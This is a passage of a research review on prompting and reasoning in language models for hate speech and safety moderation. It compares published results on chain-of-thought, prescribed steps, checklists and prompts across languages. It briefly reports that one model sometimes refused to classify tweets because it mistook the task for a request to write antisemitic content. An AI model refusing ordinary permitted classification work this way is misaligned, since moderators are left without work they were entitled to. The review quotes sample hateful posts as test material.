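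Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found much the same pattern in real models. They tested safety detection, which means deciding whether a message to a chatbot or its reply is unsafe. This is a broader task than hate speech classification. They measured the probability of the label "Unsafe", either immediately or after the model had written its reasoning, and averaged the results over nine test sets:

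| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
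| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Recall at the strict threshold fell for all nine. Accuracy rose for seven, but often by very little. The fine-tuned model gained almost 4 points, but this made it only 0.6 points more accurate than the original Llama-3 8B was without reasoning. Its training data contained written reasoning, and after training it was less accurate than the original model when both answered directly.

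To find the cause, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of "Unsafe" at that point. For one harmless message, the probability rose steadily from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. It also rose steadily on average across the models' false alarms. By the end, the models gave their wrong answers almost as high a probability as their right ones, so no threshold could separate the two.

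If one post in 100 is hateful, a recall of 40% at this false alarm rate gives a precision of 29%, while a recall of 14% gives 12%. This difference matters most to a platform that removes posts automatically. The disadvantage nearly disappears if human reviewers can handle a false alarm rate of 15%. At that rate, Qwen2.5 32B had a recall of 78% with or without reasoning.

Few models come close to a 1% false alarm rate by default. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, general-purpose models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average. A platform that wants very few false alarms therefore needs to set its own threshold.

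The simplest remedy is to run the model with and without step-by-step reasoning and average the two scores. For Qwen2.5 32B, this gave an accuracy of 82.2% and a recall of 33.0% at a 1% false alarm rate, close to the better result on each measure. Telling the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped, raising QwQ-32B's recall on one test set from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct answers generally remained better.

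Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. On several test sets, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave a recall of zero at a 1% false alarm rate. This is a problem for anyone using commercial reasoning models that don't reveal their token probabilities, because stated confidence may be the only score available.

### Does reasoning make swear words count for more?

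Models often treat swearing as a sign of hate, and reasoning could correct or strengthen this tendency. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on HateCheck in *Profanity as a cue*, published in the proceedings of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. They used four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without a chain-of-thought prompt.

The researchers changed the swearing but left the rest of each sentence alone. In one test they replaced a swear word with a mask, so that "The fucking train is late again" became "The <mask> train is late again". In another they replaced the word with a tag that showed only that there was profanity. In the third they took a clean sentence and added a swear word at the end that targeted nobody.

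Masking profanity made all the models miss more of the hateful sentences that had contained it, and it removed most of the false positives on harmless ones. Some of the misses may not be model errors, because a sentence can stop being hateful once the offensive word is gone. Adding profanity to harmless sentences is a cleaner test because it shouldn't change their labels. It caused large drops in accuracy, especially for the larger models.

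The paper's introduction and conclusion differ on the effect of reasoning. According to the introduction, chain-of-thought often amplifies the models' sensitivity to profanity, but according to the conclusion, it reduces errors triggered by profanity mainly in larger models and may worsen them in smaller ones. The detailed results are also mixed. With reasoning, models often lost less accuracy on hateful sentences after masking but did worse on the original harmless sentences that contained swearing.

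The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. After the request to think step by step, it included the instruction "First, check whether the text contains profanity or offensive language." A model that starts by writing "The text contains profanity" builds its reasoning around a misleading cue. The experiment therefore doesn't show that free reasoning makes models more sensitive to swearing. Testing the prompt without that instruction would be easy and much more informative.

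Ye and colleagues also tested the models on REACT, a set of posts in several languages. When the prompt already contained examples, reasoning generally made the models worse at recognising hate. This fits the pattern that examples and other additions to the prompt partly substitute for each other.

Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation, coped better with the changes in profanity without any reasoning. But *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that it flagged many posts in which people used a slur for their own group in a reclaimed, friendly way.

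### Can the written reasons be trusted as explanations?

Even if reasoning doesn't improve the label, a moderator might want it as an explanation. But a model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) introduces a way to check this automatically.

Their score is the average of four parts. The first checks that the explanation states a conclusion, and the second whether the words it quotes from the post affected the label. The third checks whether the explanation names a protected group, and the fourth whether the label, quotation and group are consistent. The second part is the most revealing. For a post that the model calls hateful, it is

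|p(post) − p(post with the quoted words masked)|

where p is the model's probability that the text is hateful. Suppose a model gives the joke about the bikes a probability of 0.90 and quotes "lock up your bikes" as its reason. If masking those words lowers the probability to 0.20, the quotation scores 0.70. If the model quotes "next door" instead and the probability only falls to 0.88, the quotation scores 0.02.

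Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets. On HateCheck, models with similar accuracy had very different quotation scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Quotation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Llama 8B | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Mistral 7B classified 85% of the sentences correctly, but masking the words it gave as its reason hardly changed its answer. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of why it flagged a post. However, masking can have little effect even when the quoted words did influence the answer. If a post contains two insults and the explanation quotes only one, the other may be enough to keep the predicted probability of hate speech high.

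The quotation score is less useful when a model labels most posts harmless. For posts labelled harmless, the formula is reversed, so a quotation scores well if masking it changes nothing. GPT-4o had its highest quotation score, 0.85, on the HASOC dataset, where its F1 was only 0.32. It probably labelled most of the posts harmless and scored well because masking its quotations had no effect.

Human judgments give the method some support. Three annotators assessed 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, and the program's assessments matched theirs about as well as theirs matched one another's. When the model's label conflicted with the dataset's, the annotators agreed with the model's label 75% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 23% of the time if it didn't. Conflicts where the explanation scores high may therefore be a good place to look for mistakes in the dataset.

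But an explanation can score highly and still be wrong. One post compared "white trash" unfavourably with styrofoam and called the Ku Klux Klan despicable. The dataset labels it harmless, presumably because the insult is aimed at the Klan. The model labelled it hateful because "white trash" is a slur against white people, and its explanation received the maximum score of 1. The quotation did affect the model's label, and the group was protected, but the model had arguably misunderstood the post.

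The score also measures only whether the quoted words mattered, so the reasoning could still have had no effect on the label. But in the experiment where Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the probability of the label changed as the reasoning got longer, which suggests that the reasoning often does affect the label. A moderator can therefore use the reasons to see what the model may have misread, but should still check them against the post.

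### Switching the thinking on and off

There seems to be no published test of how well current reasoning models classify the same hateful and harmless posts with thinking switched on and then off. The closest is the safety experiment with QwQ-32B, K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1, in which switching thinking off barely changed accuracy but greatly improved recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence. *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on hateful videos. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, had about 65% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model, performed about as well. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

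A strong current model can do very well without writing an explanation. GPT-6 Sol got its near-perfect HateCheck score when Paschalides and colleagues asked it only for a label. However, a commercial model may do hidden reasoning before it answers, so a label-only answer doesn't rule out reasoning.

The controls for hidden reasoning also differ between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's "none" setting switched reasoning off, but the lowest setting for Google's Gemini 3 Flash still allowed a little. If two commercial models give different results with thinking "off", the reason could therefore be that one is still reasoning more than the other.

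Open models allow a cleaner test. Qwen3 uses the same weights in its thinking and no-thinking modes, and the no-thinking prompt differs only by adding an empty block where the reasoning would go. Researchers could run both modes on HateCheck and on a sample of ordinary posts, and measure recall at several false alarm rates. This would show whether the loss that Chegini and colleagues found in safety detection also occurs with hate speech.

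## Does it help to prescribe the steps?

When a model reasons freely, it may focus on a swear word and never check whether the speaker is quoting someone. Prescribing the steps lets the prompt writer decide what the model checks, which helps only if the steps are well chosen. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the prompt told the models to check for profanity first, which may have made them more sensitive to swearing. In the German competition tests, splitting the task into three yes-or-no questions did no better than asking the model to think step by step.

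A single prompt can contain all the questions. The model then answers them in order and picks the label from P(y | x, a₁, …, aₖ), where x is the post and a₁ to aₖ are the model's answers. Alternatively, a program can ask each question in a separate prompt and combine the answers with a rule, y = f(a₁, …, aₖ). Separate prompts keep a mistake on one question from affecting the answers to the others, but they also prevent the model from using its earlier answers.

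### An early chain of questions

*Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents HateGuard, an early system of this kind, which ran on GPT-4. Its questions follow a definition of hate speech. The model first lists the identities and named people in the post, then looks for derogatory words, ignoring casual swearing. If it finds any, it decides whether they are aimed at those people and incite hate against them. It gives its conclusion after these steps.

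The question about aim prevents an obvious false alarm. A tweet that admires the scenes at Chinese New Year and complains about a "stupid camera" mentions a group and contains an insult, but the insult is aimed at the camera. The question about derogatory words, however, can make a model miss hate speech. The joke about immigrants and bikes contains no such word, so a model that followed the chain literally would stop there and call the post harmless.

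HateGuard was designed for sudden waves of hate, such as those during the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. When a new target such as "anti-maskers" appears, a program adds it to the questions, so nobody has to retrain a model. On 4,000 labelled tweets, HateGuard's reported accuracy was between 10.59% and 88% higher than that of the existing models tested.

This prompt had an advantage because GPT-4 was following much the same procedure as the annotators whose labels it had to match. Their instructions also started with whether the tweet mentioned a person or group, then asked whether it contained derogatory language and whether that language was aimed at that person or group. Basing a prompt on the annotators' instructions is sensible, but the advantage would probably shrink on a dataset labelled in some other way.

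### Five steps for recognising antisemitism

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) compared prescribed steps with free reasoning more directly in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*. They used 11,315 English tweets from 2019 to 2023 about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Annotators had labelled 1,953 of them (17%) antisemitic.

The annotators labelled the test data using a contested definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which many governments have adopted. It describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". This wording is vague, so the definition relies heavily on its eleven examples. Several concern Israel, and critics fear that these restrict free speech. Under the most disputed one, calling Israel's existence a racist endeavour may be antisemitic. According to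 the accompanying text, criticism of Israel similar to that made of any other country is not antisemitic.

The researchers wrote five prompts:

| Prompt | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Bare question | A request to classify the tweet, with no definition |
| Short definition | The question and the IHRA's core definition |
| Long policy | The question, the definition and its examples, 767 tokens in all |
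| Step by step | The long policy and "Let's think step by step" |
| Guided-CoT | The long policy and five prescribed steps |

The five steps in Guided-CoT tell the model to:

1. split the tweet into parts and explain each one;
2. identify what kind of statement it is, such as sarcasm, criticism, a quotation, news or coded language;
3. check whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it;
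4. assess whether the tweet potentially fits the IHRA definition and examples;
5. decide whether the author's stance towards Jews is favourable.

The eight open models came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, had 8 to 70 billion parameters, and dated from July 2024 to March 2025. The researchers dropped the two Gemma models from the main comparison because they labelled far too many tweets antisemitic. With the other six, they ran each prompt, except the bare question, 30 times per tweet and took the majority answer.

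Guided-CoT beat the step-by-step prompt on all six models, raising F1 on the antisemitic class by 0.03 to 0.13. Llama-3.1 8B gained the most. Llama-3.1 70B scored highest, at 0.66, which was 0.09 higher than it scored with either the long policy alone or the step-by-step prompt. The margin of error for these differences is about 0.02, so even the smallest gain is probably real.

The best prompt also did slightly better than a fine-tuned model. Llama 70B with Guided-CoT scored 0.73 on an earlier version of the dataset with 6,941 tweets. The published score for a GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 22,000 labelled examples was 0.70. But about a third of the tweets that Llama flagged were not antisemitic according to the annotators. The 30 runs added very little, since a single run with random sampling turned off scored 0.72.

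### More text, or better questions?

Guided-CoT, which prescribes five steps, also made the models write more. Llama 8B averaged 196 tokens per tweet with the step-by-step prompt and 483 with Guided-CoT. Mistral 8B wrote 65 tokens with the step-by-step prompt, almost the same as with the long policy alone, and 513 with Guided-CoT. For Mistral 8B, the comparison is therefore between prescribed steps and hardly any reasoning.

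The DeepSeek model's results are the best evidence that the choice of questions matters as well. The model was already trained to reason before answering, and the five steps lengthened its output only from 474 to 523 tokens, but its score still rose by at least 0.03.

Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. Removing any one of the questions about sarcasm and quotation, raising awareness, or the author's stance lowered every model's scores. Splitting the tweet into parts helped only Mistral 8B, whose F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.44 without that step.

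Surprisingly, most models may have done slightly better without the fourth step, the instruction to compare the tweet with the definition. The definition itself was still in the prompt when this step was removed. One possible cause is the instruction's wording, because many tweets about Israel "potentially" fit some part of a long policy.

One of Llama 70B's replies shows how this step can go wrong. A typo had turned the word "likes" into a slur for Jews in an otherwise harmless tweet. At the fourth step, the model wrote that the tweet did not target Jews, then falsely added that the IHRA definition lists the slur as an example of antisemitism. After inventing this match with the policy, the model labelled the tweet antisemitic.

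Asking the right question doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Another tweet mocked conspiracy theories by sarcastically remarking that George Soros might not control all Jews after all. Llama 70B identified the irony at the second step but still concluded that the author was spreading the theory. In a sample of 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong with Guided-CoT, 25% were quotations or news reports, although the second step mentions both. Some of the 260 may not be real mistakes, because the annotators could also see images, links and replies.

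### Refusals, and the effect of a longer policy

Prescribed steps also made some models more likely to give a usable answer. Llama 8B sometimes refused because it mistook the request for one to write antisemitic content, but with Guided-CoT it refused only 0.07% of the time. The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the refusals, since all five included the instruction to "classify the following Twitter post as antisemitic", which sounds a little like an order to reach that verdict.

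Other models failed in different ways. The Gemma models often returned "Potentially" or a statement that more context was needed, and Guided-CoT made these responses less common. Qwen's QwQ 32B sometimes repeated itself until it reached the 2,048-token limit, mainly when the prompt contained the long policy.

In the single-run comparison, the researchers left out every tweet for which any model gave an unusable answer, about a quarter of the data. If those tweets were harder than average, the scores are too high. The 30-run comparison avoids this problem because every tweet received at least one valid answer.

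Adding the short definition to the bare question left most scores unchanged or slightly lower, much as in the earlier tests of definitions. Replacing the short definition with the long policy raised most models' scores but lowered those of Llama 8B and Mistral 24B, whether the researchers used one run, an average of five or a majority vote. When asked to define antisemitism, neither model mentioned the IHRA, and Patel and colleagues suggest that the two models' training data contained less of the IHRA definition. But the DeepSeek model did not mention the IHRA either, and the long policy improved its score.

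All six models did better with Guided-CoT than with the short definition. This suggests that teams required to use a long policy should add questions to guide the model through it. The researchers didn't test the five steps with the short definition, so the examples may be unnecessary if the prompt contains good questions.

### Ten questions and a decision tree

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) replace the question of whether a post is hate speech with ten yes-or-no questions, which their program puts to the model in separate prompts. Each prompt also includes a short explanation of what the question covers and ten solved examples with reasons. If the model refuses or gives an unclear reply, the program records whichever answer, "Yes" or "No", has the higher probability.

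Here is how the joke "A family of immigrants has moved in next door, so lock up your bikes" might do. The questions are paraphrased and the answers are invented:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the post target people for a protected trait? | Yes | It is about immigrants |
| 2. Is it insulting about them? | Yes | It implies that they steal |
| 3. Does it use a slur or negative stereotype? | Yes | It relies on the stereotype of the immigrant thief |
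| 4. Does it dehumanise or demonise them? | No | It treats them as petty thieves, not as monsters |
| 5. Does it blame or accuse them because of who they are? | Yes | It gives no other reason to suspect them |
| 6. Does it call for exclusion or unequal rights? | No | It suggests only locking up bikes |
| 7. Does it threaten them or wish them harm? | No | It mentions no harm to them |
| 8. Does it call for violence? | No | It mentions no violence |
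| 9. Is the speaker serious, and not quoting, reporting or joking? | Unclear | It is a joke, but the speaker may mean it |
| 10. Would members of the group reasonably feel attacked? | Yes | It presents the new neighbours as criminals |

The ninth question is the difficult one because it treats joking and endorsing as opposites, when people often do both at once. The model must still answer Yes or No, so the checklist leaves it to make the hard judgement within that one question.

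The program converts the answers into a row of ten ones and zeros and passes it to a decision tree, a small flow chart learned from labelled posts. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict, which is "hateful" if most of the training posts that followed the same route were hateful.

In the tree for Mistral 24B, the question about slurs and stereotypes comes first. One comment said that women "ain't shit". The model answered that the comment contained a slur or stereotype, that the speaker meant it, and that the comment made no threat, dehumanised women, and did not blame them for anything. Of the training posts that followed this path, 60% were hateful, so the tree labelled the comment hateful, which matched the dataset's label.

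A moderator can see which answers led to that verdict and dispute any of them. But 40% of the training posts that followed the same route were labeled not hateful. One comment that followed this route called people dirty, using a variant of the n-word, but the dataset labels it "not hateful". Girón and colleagues call that label a clear mistake. That may be right, but many Black speakers use that variant casually, and none of the ten questions is about who is speaking.

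The trees relied mainly on the questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. They hardly used the three that define hate speech, which ask about a protected target, insulting content and the likely effect on the group. The researchers suggest that these add little because a post that dehumanises a group must already target and insult it. A platform could perhaps drop them and use seven prompts instead of ten. The trees' reliance on endorsement also fits the antisemitism tests, where asking what a post's author was doing with the words helped but asking again about the definition did not.

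### Does the checklist beat a direct question?

Girón and colleagues tested eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measured AUC, the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For each test set, they trained the trees only on other datasets. These are averages over the eight models:

| Test set | Direct question | Checklist |
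|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| HateCheck | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| HateXplain | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The checklist did better overall on each of the five datasets, and six of the eight models improved on all of them. The 1-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse on two datasets, and a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse on one.

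However, the checklist had other advantages that the direct question lacked, besides its separate questions. Its prompts contained solved examples and explanations, and its tree was trained on labelled posts. Adding a few good examples and a short policy to the direct question might have closed some of the gap.

The scoring method may also have mattered. For the direct question, the researchers used the probability of "Yes" after the model had written a short justification. In safety detection, Chegini and colleagues found that written reasoning makes a model almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, which would lower AUC. The tree's scores are shares of training posts, such as 60%, so they don't have this problem. Part of the checklist's gain may therefore come from better scores for borderline posts rather than a better understanding of them.

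A fairer test would give both versions the same information, as Paschalides and colleagues do in their comparison of direct and decomposed classification. Both prompts contain the definition, the decision rule and the list of component questions, and they differ only in whether the model has to answer each question.

Girón and colleagues also compared the checklist with fine-tuning the same eight models. This table shows the average AUC when they tested each system on the dataset it was trained on and on the four others:

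| Training data | Checklist, same dataset | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuned, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning did much better on the dataset that supplied the training posts. On other datasets the two methods were close, with fine-tuning slightly ahead on average. Both clearly outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, which scored between 0.67 and 0.74 on other datasets.

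The checklist keeps a larger share of its original score when the data changes, which is why the researchers call it more robust, but this partly reflects a lower starting score. For a platform that wants the most accurate labels, the score itself matters more, and that depended on the model and the training data. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, all eight models scored higher on other datasets with fine-tuning than with the checklist. After training on HateXplain, five of the eight did better with the checklist, and Mistral 24B scored 0.90 with it but only 0.66 with fine-tuning. The checklist's more dependable advantages are that moderators can inspect each answer and that adapting to new labels means retraining only the tree, which takes very little time.

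Running the model is much slower. Answering all ten questions took 0.2 to 2.7 seconds per post on one graphics card, depending on the model. At the slowest rate, 10,000 posts would take seven and a half hours.

### Giving the model the missing step

None of these lists includes a step in which the model states what a post implies. That step may be the most useful one for politely worded hostility. *SoftHateBench* breaks such posts into an argument with stated and unstated parts. A post might say that groups that increase crime harm the community, and that a certain group has increased crime in the town. The unstated premise is that this group harms the community. An unstated rule, that people should control whatever causes harm, then leads to the conclusion that the town should expel the group.

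As described earlier, Qwen3-4B caught far more of the hardest posts when the prompt stated the premise. Also stating the rule raised its detection rate only from 92.4% to 94.2%. Two other small models also improved at each stage. It might therefore be enough for a prompt to ask for one unstated premise rather than the whole argument.

That prompt still needs testing, because the experiment gave the models the premise instead of asking them to find it. A model asked to find a hostile premise might invent one for a harmless post, such as one saying that the new neighbours are immigrants and brought a cake.

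This is a serious risk because models already struggle to tell hostile posts from non-hostile ones. The researchers made non-hostile versions of hostile posts by reversing each post's conclusion and generating a new argument to support it. On a mix of both kinds, GPT-5 mini classified 73% correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 62%, although both scored about 95% on HateCheck. Asking models to state the premise for both kinds of post would show whether the step helps them tell the two apart or only makes them more likely to label any post hostile.

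### Should every post get the same steps?

Many posts can be classified without identifying a hidden premise or working through a ten-question checklist. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents FAID, a system that chooses a method for each comment. A small BERT model, trained on 15 labelled comments, first sorts each comment into one of three types.

"Shallow" comments have an obvious meaning, and another small BERT classifier labels them. "Targeted" comments allude to a group or event. Calling the Atlantic a big cup of bubble tea, for example, may allude to enslaved people traders threw overboard. A large language model explains the allusion, and a BERT classifier judges the comment and explanation together. "Context-dependent" comments, such as sarcastic praise for a woman's clothes, go to a large language model with a "playbook" of numbered rules for inferring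 the missing background.

The playbook is the part closest to a prompt that prescribes steps, but a program writes most of it, starting from a short version written by hand. The language model classifies a labelled comment and cites the rules it used. The program then uses further prompts to criticise the model's reasoning, revise the rules and reject changes that fit only that comment, and the model tries again. The process uses five hateful and five harmless comments, and the finished playbook contains no labelled examples.

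On two English datasets, FAID using GPT-4 had an accuracy of 82.3% and 69.6%, compared with 75.4% and 64.5% for GPT-4 with five examples, so FAID's method helped. On two Chinese datasets, FAID using DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.7% and 91.3%, compared with 71.9% and 82.9% for GPT-4. But when FAID used GPT-4 on the Chinese datasets, it scored 70.0% and 81.3%, slightly below GPT-4 alone, so the gain in Chinese may come from the change of model.

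To check whether each type needs its own method, the researchers swapped the methods around. These are the accuracies in percent for the cheapest and the most elaborate method:

| Dataset | Shallow, small classifier | Shallow, playbook | Context-dependent, small classifier | Context-dependent, playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (English) | 81.6 | 88.8 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| LHd (English) | 63.7 | 71.0 | 60.4 | 68.1 |
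| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 79.5 | 83.8 | 60.7 | 69.5 |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 89.8 | 76.3 | 85.6 | 91.0 |

The playbook improved accuracy on context-dependent comments in all four datasets. But it also did better on shallow comments in three of them, and on LHd it helped both types by almost the same amount. The reason to send shallow comments to the small classifier is therefore speed, since the classifier took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per comment, while the playbook took seconds or tens of seconds.

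Better sorting would add little accuracy. When human annotators, rather than BERT, assigned the types, overall accuracy rose by 3 points on one dataset and less than 1 point on two others, and fell slightly on the fourth. A simpler design, such as sending a comment to the language model only when the small classifier is unsure, might work about as well, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

FAID made about 0.7 language-model calls per comment, compared with 2.47 for DuPL, in which language models debate the suspicious parts of a comment. Making fewer calls cut the average time on SBIC from 6.4 seconds to 1.8. The saving could be larger on a platform, where most posts are ordinary and harmless, if the sorter recognises them as shallow.

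## Does the best prompt change from one language to another?

Of the prompts Guo and colleagues tested, the chain-of-thought prompt performed best on English posts and worst on Chinese ones, but the Chinese posts were also about a different subject. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) ran a much wider test in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* and concluded that each language often needs its own prompt.

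The tests used real posts in eight languages, with 2,000 posts for most languages, 1,500 for French and 1,000 for Arabic. The models were Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 and BloomZ (7 billion each), and Aya-101, which Cohere trained on more than 100 languages. All the instructions were in English.

The 14 zero-shot prompts included a general prompt, a definition-based one, and one that defined hate speech, toxic language and offensive language so that the model could tell them apart. Others told the model to act as a community moderator or asked it to consider the culture of the language's speakers. An "entailment" prompt asked whether it follows from the post that the post contains hate speech. The few-shot prompts added one, three or five examples per class from the training data.

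Two of the prompts don't do what their names suggest. The "chain-of-thought" prompt lists three steps but forbids any explanation, and the software cut replies off after ten tokens, so the model had no room to write the steps out. The "translate" prompt calls for an English translation but allows only yes or no as an answer, so the model never wrote a translation either.

These are the best macro F1 scores for each language, multiplied by 100. The encoder column shows the better of two fine-tuned encoders:

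| Language | Best zero-shot prompt | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Translate | 64.8 | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Portuguese | Moderator role with steps | 73.4 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| German | General | 67.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| French | Entailment | 55.6 | 52.2 | 51.6 |
| Italian | Three definitions | 75.9 | 76.6 | 79.7 |
| Turkish | Classify as hateful or not | 76.2 | 81.8 | 92.7 |
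| Hindi | Three definitions | 53.8 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| Arabic | Entailment | 70.6 | 67.4 | 70.3 |

Across eight languages, six different prompts scored highest in at least one. Adding examples to the prompt helped most in German and Turkish, while scores fell in Arabic and French. But the Arabic test had only about 225 hateful posts and the French one about 165, so drops of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The Arabic drop is also specific to Qwen2.5, since Llama-3.1 gained 2 points from examples.

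### Language, model or luck?

Many of the best prompts won by very little. With Qwen2.5 in Spanish, the "translate" prompt scored 64.79 and a prompt asking for the target group scored 64.77. Four more prompts were within 3 points, which is about the margin of error. Another sample of Spanish posts might well have produced a different winner.

The paper gives full results only for Spanish and Portuguese. Some of them are:

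| Prompt | Spanish, Llama | Spanish, Qwen | Spanish, Aya | Portuguese, Llama | Portuguese, Qwen | Portuguese, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 40.1 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 45.0 | 42.7 | 71.1 |
| Classify as hateful or not | 63.1 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 70.6 | 45.7 |
| Definition | 62.2 | 42.4 | 63.7 | 45.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| Three definitions | 62.8 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| Moderator role with steps | 55.4 | 59.9 | 26.9 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 40.6 |
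| Translate | 55.9 | 64.8 | 39.1 | 69.4 | 60.4 | 64.0 |

Each model had a prompt that worked well in both Spanish and Portuguese. Aya did best in both languages when given the definition. Llama came within a point of its best score in each language with the three definitions, and Qwen came within 3 points when asked to classify the comment as hateful or not. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the language, but this may not hold for Hindi or Arabic, because Spanish and Portuguese are so similar.

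Some of the very low scores may come from the scoring. With a definition and examples in Portuguese, Qwen scored 71.7 with one example per class, 71.4 with three and 47.6 with five. It is hard to see why two more examples per class would lower the score so much, but 47.6 is almost exactly two thirds of 71.4. A single reply that is neither yes nor no could cause this drop if the software treats it as a third class with an F1 of zero, because macro F1 then averages three numbers instead of two. The same ratio appears several times in the results. The paper also reports Llama's five-example score on the Spanish HateCheck as 87.4 in one place and 58.6 in another.

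If this explanation is right, the seven scores between 40 and 46 in the table above should be between 60 and 69, and most of the spread between prompts disappears. The German result might also change. Llama and Qwen both scored 50.2 in German with their best zero-shot prompts. Those scores would rise to about 75, and the gain from adding examples would shrink from 10 points to about 2. This is speculative without the full German scores, but it is a reason not to rely on the biggest gain in the study.

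Ghorbanpour and colleagues describe no separate set of posts for choosing prompts, so they apparently picked the best prompt for each language on the test data, which inflates its score. On 2,000 posts, the standard error of a score near 65 is about 1 point. If 14 equally good prompts had independent errors of that size, the best would look almost 2 points better than it was. The errors are not independent, because every prompt was tested on the same posts, and this reduces the inflation, but the researchers also chose among several models, which adds to it. An inflation of a point or two would erase the lead over the encoder in Portuguese but make little difference to the 14-point deficit in Spanish.

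The eight datasets also differ in more than language. The Spanish posts concern immigrants and women, for example, while people wrote the German ones to fool classifiers. The versions of HateCheck are easier to compare because they test the same abilities in each language (there was none for Turkish). Llama and Qwen both did best with the general prompt in Spanish and French, and with other prompts elsewhere. Overall performance differed much more clearly between languages. The best score with any prompt was 90 in German and 87 in Spanish, but only 72 in Arabic and 66 in Hindi.

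### How many labelled posts does it take to beat a prompt?

Ghorbanpour and colleagues also trained one of the encoders, XLM-T, on between 10 and 2,000 posts to see how many it needed to match the best prompt. XLM-T is a version of the multilingual encoder XLM-R with extra pre-training on tweets. It needed roughly 100 to 200 posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, the best prompt still matched or beat it at 2,000 posts.

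The Hindi and French scores are weak evidence about either method. Only 12% of the Hindi posts and 11% of the French ones were hateful, so a program that always answered "not hateful" would have a macro F1 of about 47 in both languages. The best scores were 59 in Hindi and 56 in French, so neither method could reliably find the hateful posts.

Prompting also used more labels than it appears to in the comparison, because the researchers took the few-shot examples from the full training set and used labelled test posts to find the best prompt. A team with a thousand or more labelled posts should therefore at least try fine-tuning.

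*When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, October 2026) supports the same conclusion in far more languages than the earlier study. It compared zero-shot prompts with fine-tuned models in 14 languages, including Urdu, Persian, Korean and Malay. The fine-tuned models were small language models from the Llama and Gemma families, rather than encoders, trained on about 2,000 to 9,000 posts per language. They beat zero-shot GPT-4o, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 in all 14 languages, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a current model might do better.

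The labelled training posts don't always have to be in the same language as the posts being classified. In the same study, a Llama-3 model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, as high as one trained on Hindi. On Persian, models trained on Arabic or Indonesian outscored the one trained on Persian, which had only 2,060 training posts. But models trained on Chinese scored 42 on Spanish and 38 on Arabic. Of the factors Bokaei and colleagues measured, similarity between the languages best predicted success.

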